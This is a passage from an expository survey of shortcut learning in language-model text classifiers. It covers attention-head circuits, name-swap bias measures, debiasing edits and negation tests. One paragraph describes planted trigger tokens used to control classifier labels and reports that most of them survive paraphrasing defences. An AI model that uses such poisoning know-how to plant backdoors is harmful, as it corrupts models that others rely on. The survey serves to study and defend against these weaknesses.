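Suppose *D* is 1.5 with the original name and −0.5 with the bad actor's name. If patching the direct path from one head to the final scores lowers *D* from 1.5 to 0.9, that path accounts for 0.6 of the total change of 2.0, or 30%. Patching the paths into that head then shows where its information came from.

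In GPT-2, the early MLP layers enrich the name's vector with information that later components can use. Heads in the late layers then attend to the name and push the logit difference towards the label that went with it in training. One of them is head 11.2, meaning head 2 in layer 11, which is the last layer because numbering starts at zero. Eshuijs and colleagues call these heads Label Heads and describe the result as "premature decisions that bypass contextual analysis", because a head can favour a label based on the name without taking the rest of the review into account.

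The researchers then tested whether the components they had found, which together form a circuit, were enough to produce the name's influence on the prediction. The circuit reproduced 57% of that influence in one test condition and 69% in the other, leaving the rest unexplained. The Label Heads also differed between training runs, so an analyst who retrains the model has to find them again.

### From the heads back to the words

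Eshuijs and colleagues turned this mechanism into a highlighting method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, which makes it possible to split the head's push towards a label into one part per token. Apart from a rescaling step before the final scores, the score of token *i* can be written as

HTA(*i*) = Σ *a*ₕ(*i*) · (*v*ₕ(*i*) · *d*), summed over the selected heads *h*

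Here *a*ₕ(*i*) is the attention weight that head *h* gives to token *i*, *v*ₕ(*i*) is the vector the head would copy from that token at a weight of 1, and *d* is the direction that raises the score of "B" relative to "A". For example, if a head gives "Freeman" a weight of 0.6 and the vector would raise the logit difference by 2 at a weight of 1, the score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A token with a high weight still scores close to zero if the vector copied from it favours neither label.

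The researchers compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients and concluded that HTA is effective for detecting shortcuts. LIME and integrated gradients try to explain the model's whole output, so the planted name has to stand out against all the words of praise and criticism. HTA measures only what the selected heads contribute. This can make a name easier to spot, but the scores leave out any influence that doesn't pass through those heads. HTA also needs access to the network's internal values, whereas LIME needs only its outputs.

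By the late layers, a token's vector also contains information about the tokens before it, so a high score for "Freeman" may partly reflect "Morgan".

### Disabling the heads

If a few heads carry most of the name's influence, disabling them should make the model less dependent on the name. Eshuijs and colleagues found that disabling them reduced the accuracy change from about 30 points to 6. Most of the remaining change was in negative reviews, where the good actor's name still turned some labels positive.

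This test removed about four fifths of the effect, more than the 57% and 69% that the circuit reproduced. The figures are compatible because disabling heads shows how much of the effect depends on them, including effects that also need other components. The circuit test shows only how much the identified components can produce without the others.

The experiment supports a causal claim about the planted names, but it covers only one small model and one type of shortcut. A planted name predicts the label from the start of training, while a real actor's name already has opinions and associations attached to it from the texts on which the model was first trained. The model may process those associations through other paths, or through heads that also process real evidence of sentiment, in which case disabling those heads could make the classifier worse at its task. Name swaps can show whether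 models trained on ordinary reviews rely on real actors' names, but not which heads are responsible.

### Shortcuts in newer models

The shortcut does not always depend on a small number of heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) examines Laya, a 421-million-parameter classifier that chooses among options written by the user. Each option has a name and a description, such as "negative" followed by a sentence about what counts as negative. Here the shortcut is the option's name instead of a person's. To test for this shortcut, the researchers moved each name to another option's description. A model that follows the descriptions should still choose the same description.

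The released model instead chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description for 53% of the questions. A version the researchers had trained further did so for 59% of the questions overall and 94% of those about sentiment.

Laya calculates an option's score at a marker token in front of the option. The researchers blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of the model's 28. On a sample of 320 questions, the share of answers that followed the misplaced name fell from 67% to 16%. Accuracy with the names in their proper places hardly changed, at 90%.

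Disabling any single head changed the result by less than nine points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. A head's attention to the names was almost unrelated to its effect. The difference from GPT-2 could come from the architecture, the training or the kind of shortcut, since all three differ. An analyst who looks for one responsible head may miss a shortcut that many heads share.

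Training can make a model rely less on a shortcut without removing its ability to use it. Khan and colleagues trained another version of the model on additional examples with changed names, and the share of answers that followed the misplaced name fell to 11%. Replacing names with neutral strings such as letters hardly helped on its own, but moving names to the wrong descriptions did. When the researchers then blocked attention to the descriptions, the share rose again to 56–58%. The model could evidently still use the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. A classifier that passes a test with swapped names may therefore return to the shortcut when the other evidence is weak.

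The researchers had expected to find the path in the first third of the network, and nine of their 12 scorable predictions failed. Their questions were also synthetic, so the result may not hold for texts written by people.

A shortcut can also override a word that a model processes correctly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six language models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters preferred the correct answer for 50.5% of these prompts and 95.2% of the same prompts without the negation. Adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in 97.4% of the pairs, but often not far enough to change the answer.

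Attention in the middle and late layers caused this by favouring words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", despite the "not". When the researchers let the last token in these layers attend only to itself and the first token, Llama's accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 67.8%. All six models improved, by 8 to 21 points. These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers report the result for whichever starting layer worked best on the same prompts.

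This shortcut came from pretraining. In saved versions of the OLMo 2 model, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered. A model can therefore have this kind of shortcut before anyone trains it to classify reviews, unlike the shortcut based on actors' names in ActorCorr. But the prompts tested knowledge of the world, so the results do not show how often "not good" misleads a sentiment classifier.

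### Removing what a name conveys

Researchers can also leave the heads in place and change the information they pass on. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for names that suggest a job applicant's race or gender. They gave language models real résumés with different names and asked whether to invite the applicant to an interview. All the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple tests, but when the prompts included details about a real company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

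To remove the difference, Karvonen and Marks first calculated a model's average internal vectors for texts about each of two groups. The difference between the averages gives a direction *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the groups along it. They then changed every vector *v* in every layer to

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

If a vector's position along *u* is 3 and the midpoint is 1, the edit changes the position to 1 and leaves the vector's components at right angles to *u* unchanged. In the four open models tested, the edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in all cases and usually to below one. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

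A small difference in interview rates does not rule out biased decisions. If changing the names gets ten applicants accepted and ten others rejected, the rates stay the same even though all 20 decisions are biased. The method also relies on a direction that many names share. The influence of one actor's name may have no such shared direction, so removing it could require a separate edit for each actor.

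Sparse autoencoders offer a finer way to separate such information. They describe a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large collection, so that researchers can switch off individual features. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a common test of how well this works. A classifier learns to recognise professions from biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers switch off the features most strongly associated with gender and calculate

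score = (*A*_after − *A*_before) / (*A*_ideal − *A*_before)

*A*_before and *A*_after are the classifier's accuracy before and after this change, and *A*_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5, because switching off the features recovered half of the lost accuracy. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method for autoencoders that consistently improved this score on the small language model Pythia 160M. As with ActorCorr, researchers can use this test only if they already know the shortcut.

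Separating a shortcut from the label inside the network may not be enough. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, each with about a billion parameters, on SST sentences with planted shortcuts. When capitalisation, one of the shortcuts, agreed with the label in 99% of the training sentences, accuracy on sentences without the shortcut fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama 3.2 and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma 3.

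Singh then estimated one direction in the models' vectors for the sentiment label and another for the shortcut. The closer the two directions were in the deeper layers, the more accuracy the models lost. Penalising this overlap during training made the models depend much less on capitalisation, but it hardly helped with a prefix that named a speaker, because the two directions were already almost at right angles. A model can store a shortcut separately from the sentiment and still use both to choose a label.

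Cleaning the training data would avoid the need to edit the network, but names are hard to remove. Mateos Salles and colleagues had language models paraphrase texts that contained planted tokens. In one test, paraphrasing cut the success rate of attempts to control the label from 50.1% to 18.8%. The paraphrases usually dropped leftover markup but kept names and dates, which look like part of the content. When the planted words in SST were "Einstein" and "Tokyo", 76% of them survived paraphrasing, and 83% of the attempts still succeeded.

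All these methods start from a suspected shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for shortcuts. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for the word "never". The researchers use statistical tests to keep only the patterns that correlate with a label. Another language model then edits texts to remove each pattern without changing their meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's predictions shift. Finally, they retrain only the classifier's last layer on data in which the confirmed patterns no longer predict the label.

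On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested this way, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on a test designed to expose such shortcuts. On SST and IMDB, the method found no pattern that the sentiment classifiers relied on. That result is weak evidence about rare names, because the language model processed only 5,000 texts per task. A name in 0.1% of reviews, which was enough to affect GPT-2, would appear in about five of those texts.

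## Measuring reliance on names by swapping them

An analyst can test whether a classifier relies on a name without access to its internal values. The analyst replaces the name with another and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, and the analyst accepts both versions as possible texts, the decision is biased with respect to the name.

If the label stays the same, the decision may still be biased, because a name that the analyst did not try might reverse it. Suppose that a share *p* of the allowed names would reverse the label. The probability that *n* names drawn at random all miss this is

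(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the names would reverse the label, 50 swaps miss all of them 61% of the time, and 300 swaps still miss them 5% of the time. Bias is therefore less likely when no swap reverses the label, but ruling it out requires trying every allowed name or using a verifier to prove that none of them reverses it, as in the work on robust explanations.

### How a name swap works

1. Find the names. Software for named entity recognition marks the people, places and organisations in a text. Alternatively, the analyst looks for "he" or "she" and puts a name in its place.
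2. Choose replacements of the same kind, for example other actors of the same gender.
3. Replace every mention of the person and leave all the other words alone. If a review says "Clint Eastwood" once and "Eastwood" later, both have to change.
4. Run the classifier on each version and compare the scores as well as the labels.

The scores show how much a name generally shifts predictions, even when no label changes. A shift too small to change the label of a glowing review can reverse the label of a lukewarm one.

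### Measures for scores and labels

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a model's score changes when one name is swapped for another. They tested a sentiment model, which scores texts from −1 to +1, and a toxicity model, which scores them from 0 to 1. The sentiment model gave "I hate Katy Perry" −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" −0.60. The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69.

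Let *f*(*x*) be the score of a comment *x*, and *f*(*x*ₙ) its score after the name *n* has replaced a pronoun. The researchers defined four measures:

- ScoreSens, for one name: the average of *f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*) over all comments.
- ScoreDev: the standard deviation of *f*(*x*ₙ) across the names, averaged over the comments.
- ScoreRange: the highest *f*(*x*ₙ) minus the lowest, averaged over the comments.
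- LabelDist: the average over the names of 1 − |*A* ∩ *A*ₙ| / |*A* ∪ *A*ₙ|, where *A* is the set of comments labelled toxic with the pronoun and *A*ₙ the set labelled toxic with the name.

For example, if a comment scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 with three different names, the scores have a range of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22.

Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources. They used the names of controversial public figures, chosen by how often people edited their Wikipedia pages.

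| Source of comments | ScoreDev, toxicity | ScoreDev, sentiment | ScoreRange, toxicity | ScoreRange, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, public figures | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.420 |
| Reddit | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0.107 | 0.376 |
| Fitocracy, a fitness forum | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.364 |
| Facebook, politicians | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.360 |

Names moved the sentiment scores more than the toxicity scores, even after allowing for the sentiment scale being twice as wide. ScoreRange depends only on the two most extreme names, so it tends to grow as the list gets longer. The standard deviation better reflects the effect of an ordinary swap, although it may still be high here because the researchers picked names likely to carry strong associations.

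ScoreSens shows whether a particular name raises or lowers the toxicity score on average. In Reddit comments, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. A name with a ScoreSens near zero can still affect individual comments, because increases in some can cancel decreases in others.

For the toxicity model, LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the score at which a comment counted as toxic. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. The share of all comments that change is smaller, because LabelDist excludes comments labelled non-toxic in both versions. If 100 comments are labelled toxic with the pronoun, and swapping in a name makes ten of them non-toxic and ten others toxic, LabelDist is 1 − 90/110, or 0.18, whether the collection has 200 comments or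 2,000. The measure also compares a name with a pronoun, so some of the changes may come from having any name in the sentence.

Names shifted the score less in comments that were already highly toxic (correlation −0.48), so a name seems to matter most when the rest of the text gives the model little evidence.

### Names from different countries

*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) swaps in ordinary names instead of famous ones. The researchers collected 8,891 English tweets, found the people's names automatically and replaced them with common names of the same gender from a given country. They made 50 random versions of each tweet per country and ran four widely used classifiers on them. The table shows how much the number of tweets with a given label rose or fell compared with the original tweets.

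| Names from | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Anger | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | −4.6% | +2.7% | +23.5% |
| United States | +5.0% | −4.9% | +4.0% | +22.0% |
| India | +7.9% | −4.4% | +8.7% | +10.0% |
| Spain | +6.0% | −6.5% | −0.4% | +6.0% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | −5.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% |

No country's names get the worst predictions in every case. Moroccan names led to far more predictions of anger, but British names led to more predictions of hate speech. Some of the large percentage increases are also relative to a small number of predictions. With British names, the hateful class grew by 23.5% while the non-hateful class shrank by only 0.2%, so the classifier must have labelled about 1% of the original tweets hateful.

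Swapping in names from any of the countries, including Britain and the United States, made the predicted sentiment more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that the swaps made the tweets slightly unnatural. It is therefore safer to compare the results for different countries with each other than with the results for the original tweets. Indian names raised the number of negative labels by 2.5 points more than British names did.

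The researchers then tested whether the sentiment model was only reacting to unfamiliar names. They measured each version's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Among versions of the same tweet, higher perplexity correlated weakly with a lower probability of positive sentiment (−0.14 overall, −0.18 for British names and −0.08 for Moroccan ones). A correlation of −0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation, so unfamiliarity explains little of the names' effect on the predictions.

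### Politicians' names

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. Seven language models classified the sentiment towards the named person, in six languages. In one sentence, "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", the sentiment should not depend on who X is.

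They measured inconsistency with entropy. If *p* is the share of names for which a sentence gets a particular label, the sentence's entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over positive, neutral and negative

and the inconsistency of a model is the average of *H* over the sentences. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 0 if every name gets the same label, 0.47 if 10% of the names get a different one, and 1 if the names split evenly between two labels. The measure describes how much the labels vary and says little about whether any single decision is biased. If just one of the 1,319 names changes the label, *H* is only about 0.009, but that one change is enough to prove decision bias.

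All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling does not explain the inconsistency. They tended to label politicians of the left and centre more positively than those of the right and far right. Politicians with similar views also got similar labels across the sentences. For example, the similarity between Joe Biden and Kamala Harris was 0.90, where 1 means identical. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

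Larger models were more accurate but also showed stronger political bias, so better general performance does not rule out reliance on names. For example, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters rated far-right politicians more negatively in Arabic, while the version with 8 billion showed no significant bias against them. A plausible reason is that larger models store more information about each politician from their training texts.

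As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician that matched their gender, birth year and country. With the invented names, the labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. This supports the view that the models were using what they had learned about the real people. However, women's names still got slightly more positive labels than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names still got less positive ones.

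### Company names in financial news

Investors use language models to judge whether news is good or bad for a company, but the models' training data may include what happened to the company later. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) describe two ways this can affect the result. Look-ahead bias occurs when the model has learned how the stock moved right after the news. What they call the distraction effect occurs when the model's general knowledge of the company interferes with its reading of the text.

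Researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's stock price, first with the company's name and then with "Blahblahblah" in its place. They also replaced product names that would identify the company, such as "Xbox" for Microsoft. One headline announced that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad news for Allergan, but good news when the name was hidden. Allergan's stock rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. GPT-3.5 may have learned about the collapse from its training data.

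To compare the two sets of answers, Glasserman and Lin simulated buying stocks after good news and betting against them after bad news. The returns are daily averages in hundredths of a percent:

| Headlines | Period | With name | Name hidden | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | up to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | from October 2021 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |
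| Collected from the web | up to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | from October 2021 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |

GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. Before that date, look-ahead bias should have favoured the headlines with names, yet hiding the names gave higher returns. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the distraction effect lowered returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. After that date, neither difference in returns is significant at the 5% level, and one favours the headlines with names, so the evidence that names harm judgements of new headlines is weak.

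Their breakdown of individual answers is closer to a test of decision bias. For the earlier Thomson Reuters headlines, hiding the name changed about 13% of the answers. In most of these cases, the name had turned a neutral answer into a positive or negative one, and those answers matched the stock's next move about half the time. For the headlines from the web, hiding the name more often had the opposite effect, turning a neutral answer into a positive or negative one. So the name influenced many answers, but it did not consistently move GPT-3.5 away from neutral.

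Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, gave seven models passages from Japanese earnings reports and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. One prompt named the company and the other did not. These shares follow from the counts they report:

| Model | Naming the company raised the rating | Naming the company lowered the rating |
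|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

For every model except Qwen2-7B, nearly all the changes were by a single point. Qwen2-7B's low figures may be misleading, because it gave usable answers to both prompts for only about a fifth as many passages as the other models did. Naming the company usually raised GPT-4o's rating and lowered Claude 3 Haiku's.

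The prompts used by Nakagawa and colleagues differ in wording as well as in the name, so an invented company name would have been a useful control. The sample passage they print also mentions Nissan, so a model may have recognised some companies even when the prompt left out the name, which would make the measured effect too small. All these models are well behind the leading ones of 2026.

What a model has memorised about companies still appears to complicate such tests. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) forecasts stock returns from the vectors that Llama-2 and the smaller RoBERTa produce for headlines. Llama-2's advantage over RoBERTa came mainly from lasting information about the firms and largely disappeared from 2021, shortly before Llama-2's training data ended. According to the paper's calculations, memory of later events could account for this pattern.

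Label changes can be rare, which makes random swapping wasteful. In *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) tested five financial sentiment models on 125,161 sentence pairs, swapping words that describe gender, race and physical traits rather than names. Changing one attribute altered the label in 0.58% to 6.05% of cases, depending on the model.

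To find these cases sooner, they ran the pairs through a small model and sorted them by how much its probabilities shifted. The first 20% of the sorted pairs contained 73% of the label changes in FinMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, while a random 20% would contain about 20% of them. The same approach could work for names if the small model's associations with them are similar to the larger model's.

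### When a swap is not a fair test

A person's name can itself carry sentiment, like the title "Titanic" in the earlier comparison between films. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the examples "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". They argue that such sentences do not invalidate trends over a large and varied collection, but a single one can invalidate a test of one decision.

A swap can also make the text false or ungrammatical. In "US President Donald Trump", most other names would contradict the title, so Elbouanani and colleagues left such sentences out. They also wrote a male and a female version of every sentence, so that a woman's name would not be followed by "in his speech". In a review of *Jaws*, replacing "Spielberg" with "Scorsese" creates a factual error, and the classifier might react to that error rather than to the new name.

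Swapping words to change a person's gender can change other things too. Hadj Kacem and colleagues used a word list that pairs "CEO" with "Assistant" as stereotypically gendered jobs. News that a CEO has resigned matters more to investors than news that an assistant has, so a different label may well be correct after the swap.

A rare name makes the text less like the model's training data, whatever the model associates with the person. To separate the effect of rarity from the effect of those associations, an analyst can compare names that are about equally common, or add invented names as a control. If an invented name changes the label as often as a famous one does, the classifier is probably sensitive to names in general rather than to the famous person's reputation.

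When no fair replacement exists, the analyst can change the model's internal vector instead of the text. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest split a text's vector into a small part from which a linear model can detect an attribute such as gender, and a remainder from which it cannot. They keep the remainder and replace the small part with the value that a regression predicts for texts with the other gender. This avoids awkward sentences, but the new vector may not match any text that someone could write. Like the edit by Karvonen and Marks, the method suits a shared attribute such as gender better than individual names, because it needs many examples of each value.

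### Hiding names from the model

The obvious remedy is to remove names before the model sees the text. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) tested this in *What is in a name?* on text embeddings, vectors that represent texts so that software can compare their meaning. In one story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second story has the same plot but calls the man Jelani, and in a third, Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. Of 14 embedding models, 13 placed the two stories about Alejandro closer together than the two with the same plot.

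The researchers also made 20 versions of film plot summaries, changing the names of people and countries. Depending on the model, the average similarity between versions was 0.68 to 0.89, where 1 would mean that the names had no effect.

They then had a language model delete the names. On ten sets of passages, they measured the probability that a pair with the same meaning would score as more similar than a pair with different meanings. This probability ranged from 0.07 to 0.71 with the names and from 0.94 to 1.00 without them. Because the ten sets were designed so that names pointed to the wrong answer, the gain is larger than it would be on ordinary text. On a standard test with machine-written summaries, removing names improved the match between the models' rankings and people's ratings for 13 of the 14 models, usually by less than 0.1 on a correlation scale, and worsened it for the other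 model.

Deleting or masking a name does not always hide who the text is about. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested anonymисation on transcripts of companies' calls with investors. When names, numbers and dates were replaced with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini could still identify 67% of the companies. When a language model masked the text and rephrased any passages that revealed the company's identity, the share fell to 9%.

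Anonymising also removes useful context. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The announcement suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Removing the name and the number makes the two announcements look the same.

To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o-mini score each transcript for how likely the company's credit rating was to fall. They used only calls that took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. A downgrade was 6.1 percentage points more likely when the score from the original text was one standard deviation higher, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 points for the two kinds of anonymised text. Sentiment scores from the original text also predicted stock returns better than those from anonymised text, for calls and for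 short headlines.

This seems to contradict Glasserman and Lin, who got better results without names. However, their clearest result comes from the period covered by GPT-3.5's training data, and Wu and colleagues used newer models and hid numbers as well as names. A loss of accuracy in forecasting also does not show that names should influence sentiment labels. A company's identity is legitimate evidence for forecasting its credit rating, but a director's identity is not evidence of whether a reviewer liked a film.

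Even a pure sentiment task may need names to show whom the sentiment is about. In one of Glasserman and Lin's headlines, AMD's stock sinks while Xilinx's soars. The news is bad for AMD and good for Xilinx, so deleting both names, or replacing both with the same word, makes it impossible to tell which company the news is good for. Separate placeholders such as "Company 1" and "Company 2" solve this problem, as long as the question put to the classifier uses the same labels. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) cites a survey finding that classifiers misjudge sentiment when they give one label to a whole document that names several entities.

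Some researchers hide only part of the identifying information. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) describes a procedure for analysts' reports that masks the company's name, its ticker symbol and the analyst's target price, but keeps other forecasts and the written arguments. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces identifying details with similar ones from other texts. This keeps the sentences natural, but the new names can bring in their own associations.

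Other methods leave the name in and correct the score. In *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) adjust for the model's existing leaning towards each company. They note that testing a model on news from after its training data ended limits look-ahead bias but not the distraction effect. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of many versions of a text, each with a different name. If every text gets the same list of replacement names, the original name can no longer affect the average. The model must run once per name, and the method only suits sentences where any of the names would be plausible.

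## Emotive words as evidence of sentiment and as shortcuts

Name swaps are a useful test because a name should usually not affect the label. They do not suit emotive words, which carry positive or negative feeling by themselves, so replacing "dreadful" with "delightful" should change the label of many reviews. Emotive words usually cause errors when a classifier relies on them and ignores the words around them.

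### Two errors in small networks

La Malfa and colleagues examined two wrong predictions from fully connected networks that took 25 words of each text as input. One network, which was 82% accurate, labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative. The other, which was 74% accurate, also labelled "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it!" negative.

They point to "not" and "dreadful" in the explanation of the first error. Together these words express mild approval, but the network used "not" as a further sign of a negative review. They attribute the second error to over-sensitivity to emotionally charged words as well. The only word in that text that could be mistaken for criticism is "isn't", which the writer uses just to invite the reader to agree.

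A classifier that adds up one number per word cannot get such texts right consistently. Let *c* be its starting score, *g* and *b* the numbers for "good" and "bad", and *n* the number for "not". A total above zero means a positive label. To label "good" positive and "not good" negative, the classifier needs

*c* + *g* > 0 and *c* + *g* + *n* < 0

so *n* must be negative. To label "bad" negative and "not bad" positive, it needs

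*c* + *b* < 0 and *c* + *b* + *n* > 0

so *n* must be positive. No value of *n* meets both conditions. If "not" occurs mostly in complaints, the best compromise is a negative *n*, which gives "not dreadful" an even lower score than "dreadful".

The network that made the first error has several layers, so it could in principle represent how "not" changes the meaning of "dreadful". But it has separate weights for each position in the text, so it must learn this effect separately for different positions. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters throughout the text, labelled the sentence correctly. It was also more accurate overall, at 89%, so the comparison does not prove that the filters were the reason.

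A robust explanation can leave out "dreadful" if every allowed replacement, such as "awful", is equally harsh, because the label stays negative whichever word is used. The absence of an emotive word from a robust explanation is therefore weak evidence that the word did not matter.

### Tests of negation and mixed opinions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models on one ability at a time with three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple sentences with a known label. Invariance tests make changes that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing a name. Directional tests make changes that should move the prediction a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

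The researchers generated many of the sentences from templates. For example, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food" and many variants. They tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on SST. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each model got wrong:

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
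|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That cabin crew is extraordinary | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| The food is not poor | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
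| Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| I used to hate this airline, although now I like it | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

The models rarely misjudged short sentences with a single emotive adjective. They failed much more often when another part of the sentence reversed the adjective's meaning or attributed the opinion to someone else. Where the error rate was near 100%, far worse than guessing, the models must have been following a consistent but wrong rule, such as going by the emotive word alone.

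By comparison, switching people's names changed between 2.4% and 15.1% of predictions. This difference does not mean that emotive words are a more common source of error in ordinary reviews. The researchers wrote the negation tests to expose a weakness, and few reviewers put an unrelated remark in the middle of a negation.

A test of negation can also measure other abilities by accident. Joshi and colleagues show this problem with a different shortcut, in a task where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes when the two sentences share most of their words. On pairs where that answer is wrong, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set also required models to handle passive sentences and words such as "probably", which were rare in the training data. Similarly, some failures on the Tuesday sentence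 may come from its odd structure rather than the negation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. Later models still made such errors despite high accuracy on standard tests. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) tested a large RoBERTa model trained on 15 sentiment tasks and a smaller model, DistilBERT. The models scored 92.4% and 91.0% on SST but failed consistently on some templates with negation.

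None of these rates can be assumed to hold for the leading models of 2026, which are far larger and trained on much more varied text. The 2026 negation study by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, discussed earlier, is only indirect evidence because it did not test sentiment.

Irony is harder to test with templates because the same words can be sincere or sarcastic. "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it!" is praise on a sunny day but a complaint in a storm. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest testing abilities such as handling negation and changes over time, but they don't include irony.

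### Strongly coloured words in a media-bias detector

Wessel and Horych (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, looked for similar shortcuts in a classifier that detects media bias, meaning slanted wording in news. The classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on sentences that experts had labelled biased or unbiased.

They applied LIME to the biased sentences, kept the five highest scores from each, and averaged the scores for each word. This gave 4,237 words with scores between −0.377 and 0.776. Most scores were low, but a few strongly emotive words, including "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", had high scores. The words with the highest scores occurred only once in the dataset.

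Wessel and Horych suspect that the model gives too much weight to rare, emotionally charged words, though they call this result only suggestive. Part of the pattern may come from the averaging. A word that occurs in 50 sentences has an average of up to 50 scores, in which high and low values balance out, while a word that occurs once keeps its single score. So rare words will tend to have the most extreme averages even if the model gives them no extra weight. The scores are also noisy, because LIME used only 100 variations of each sentence. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, raising this number from 100 to 1,000 made LIME much more precise on toxic comments.

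Even if the model does rely on such words, that is not necessarily a fault. Word choice is a large part of what makes a news report slanted, and "Bizarrely" at the start of a sentence is good evidence of the writer's attitude. But the model would be wrong to treat the word the same way when the writer is quoting someone else.

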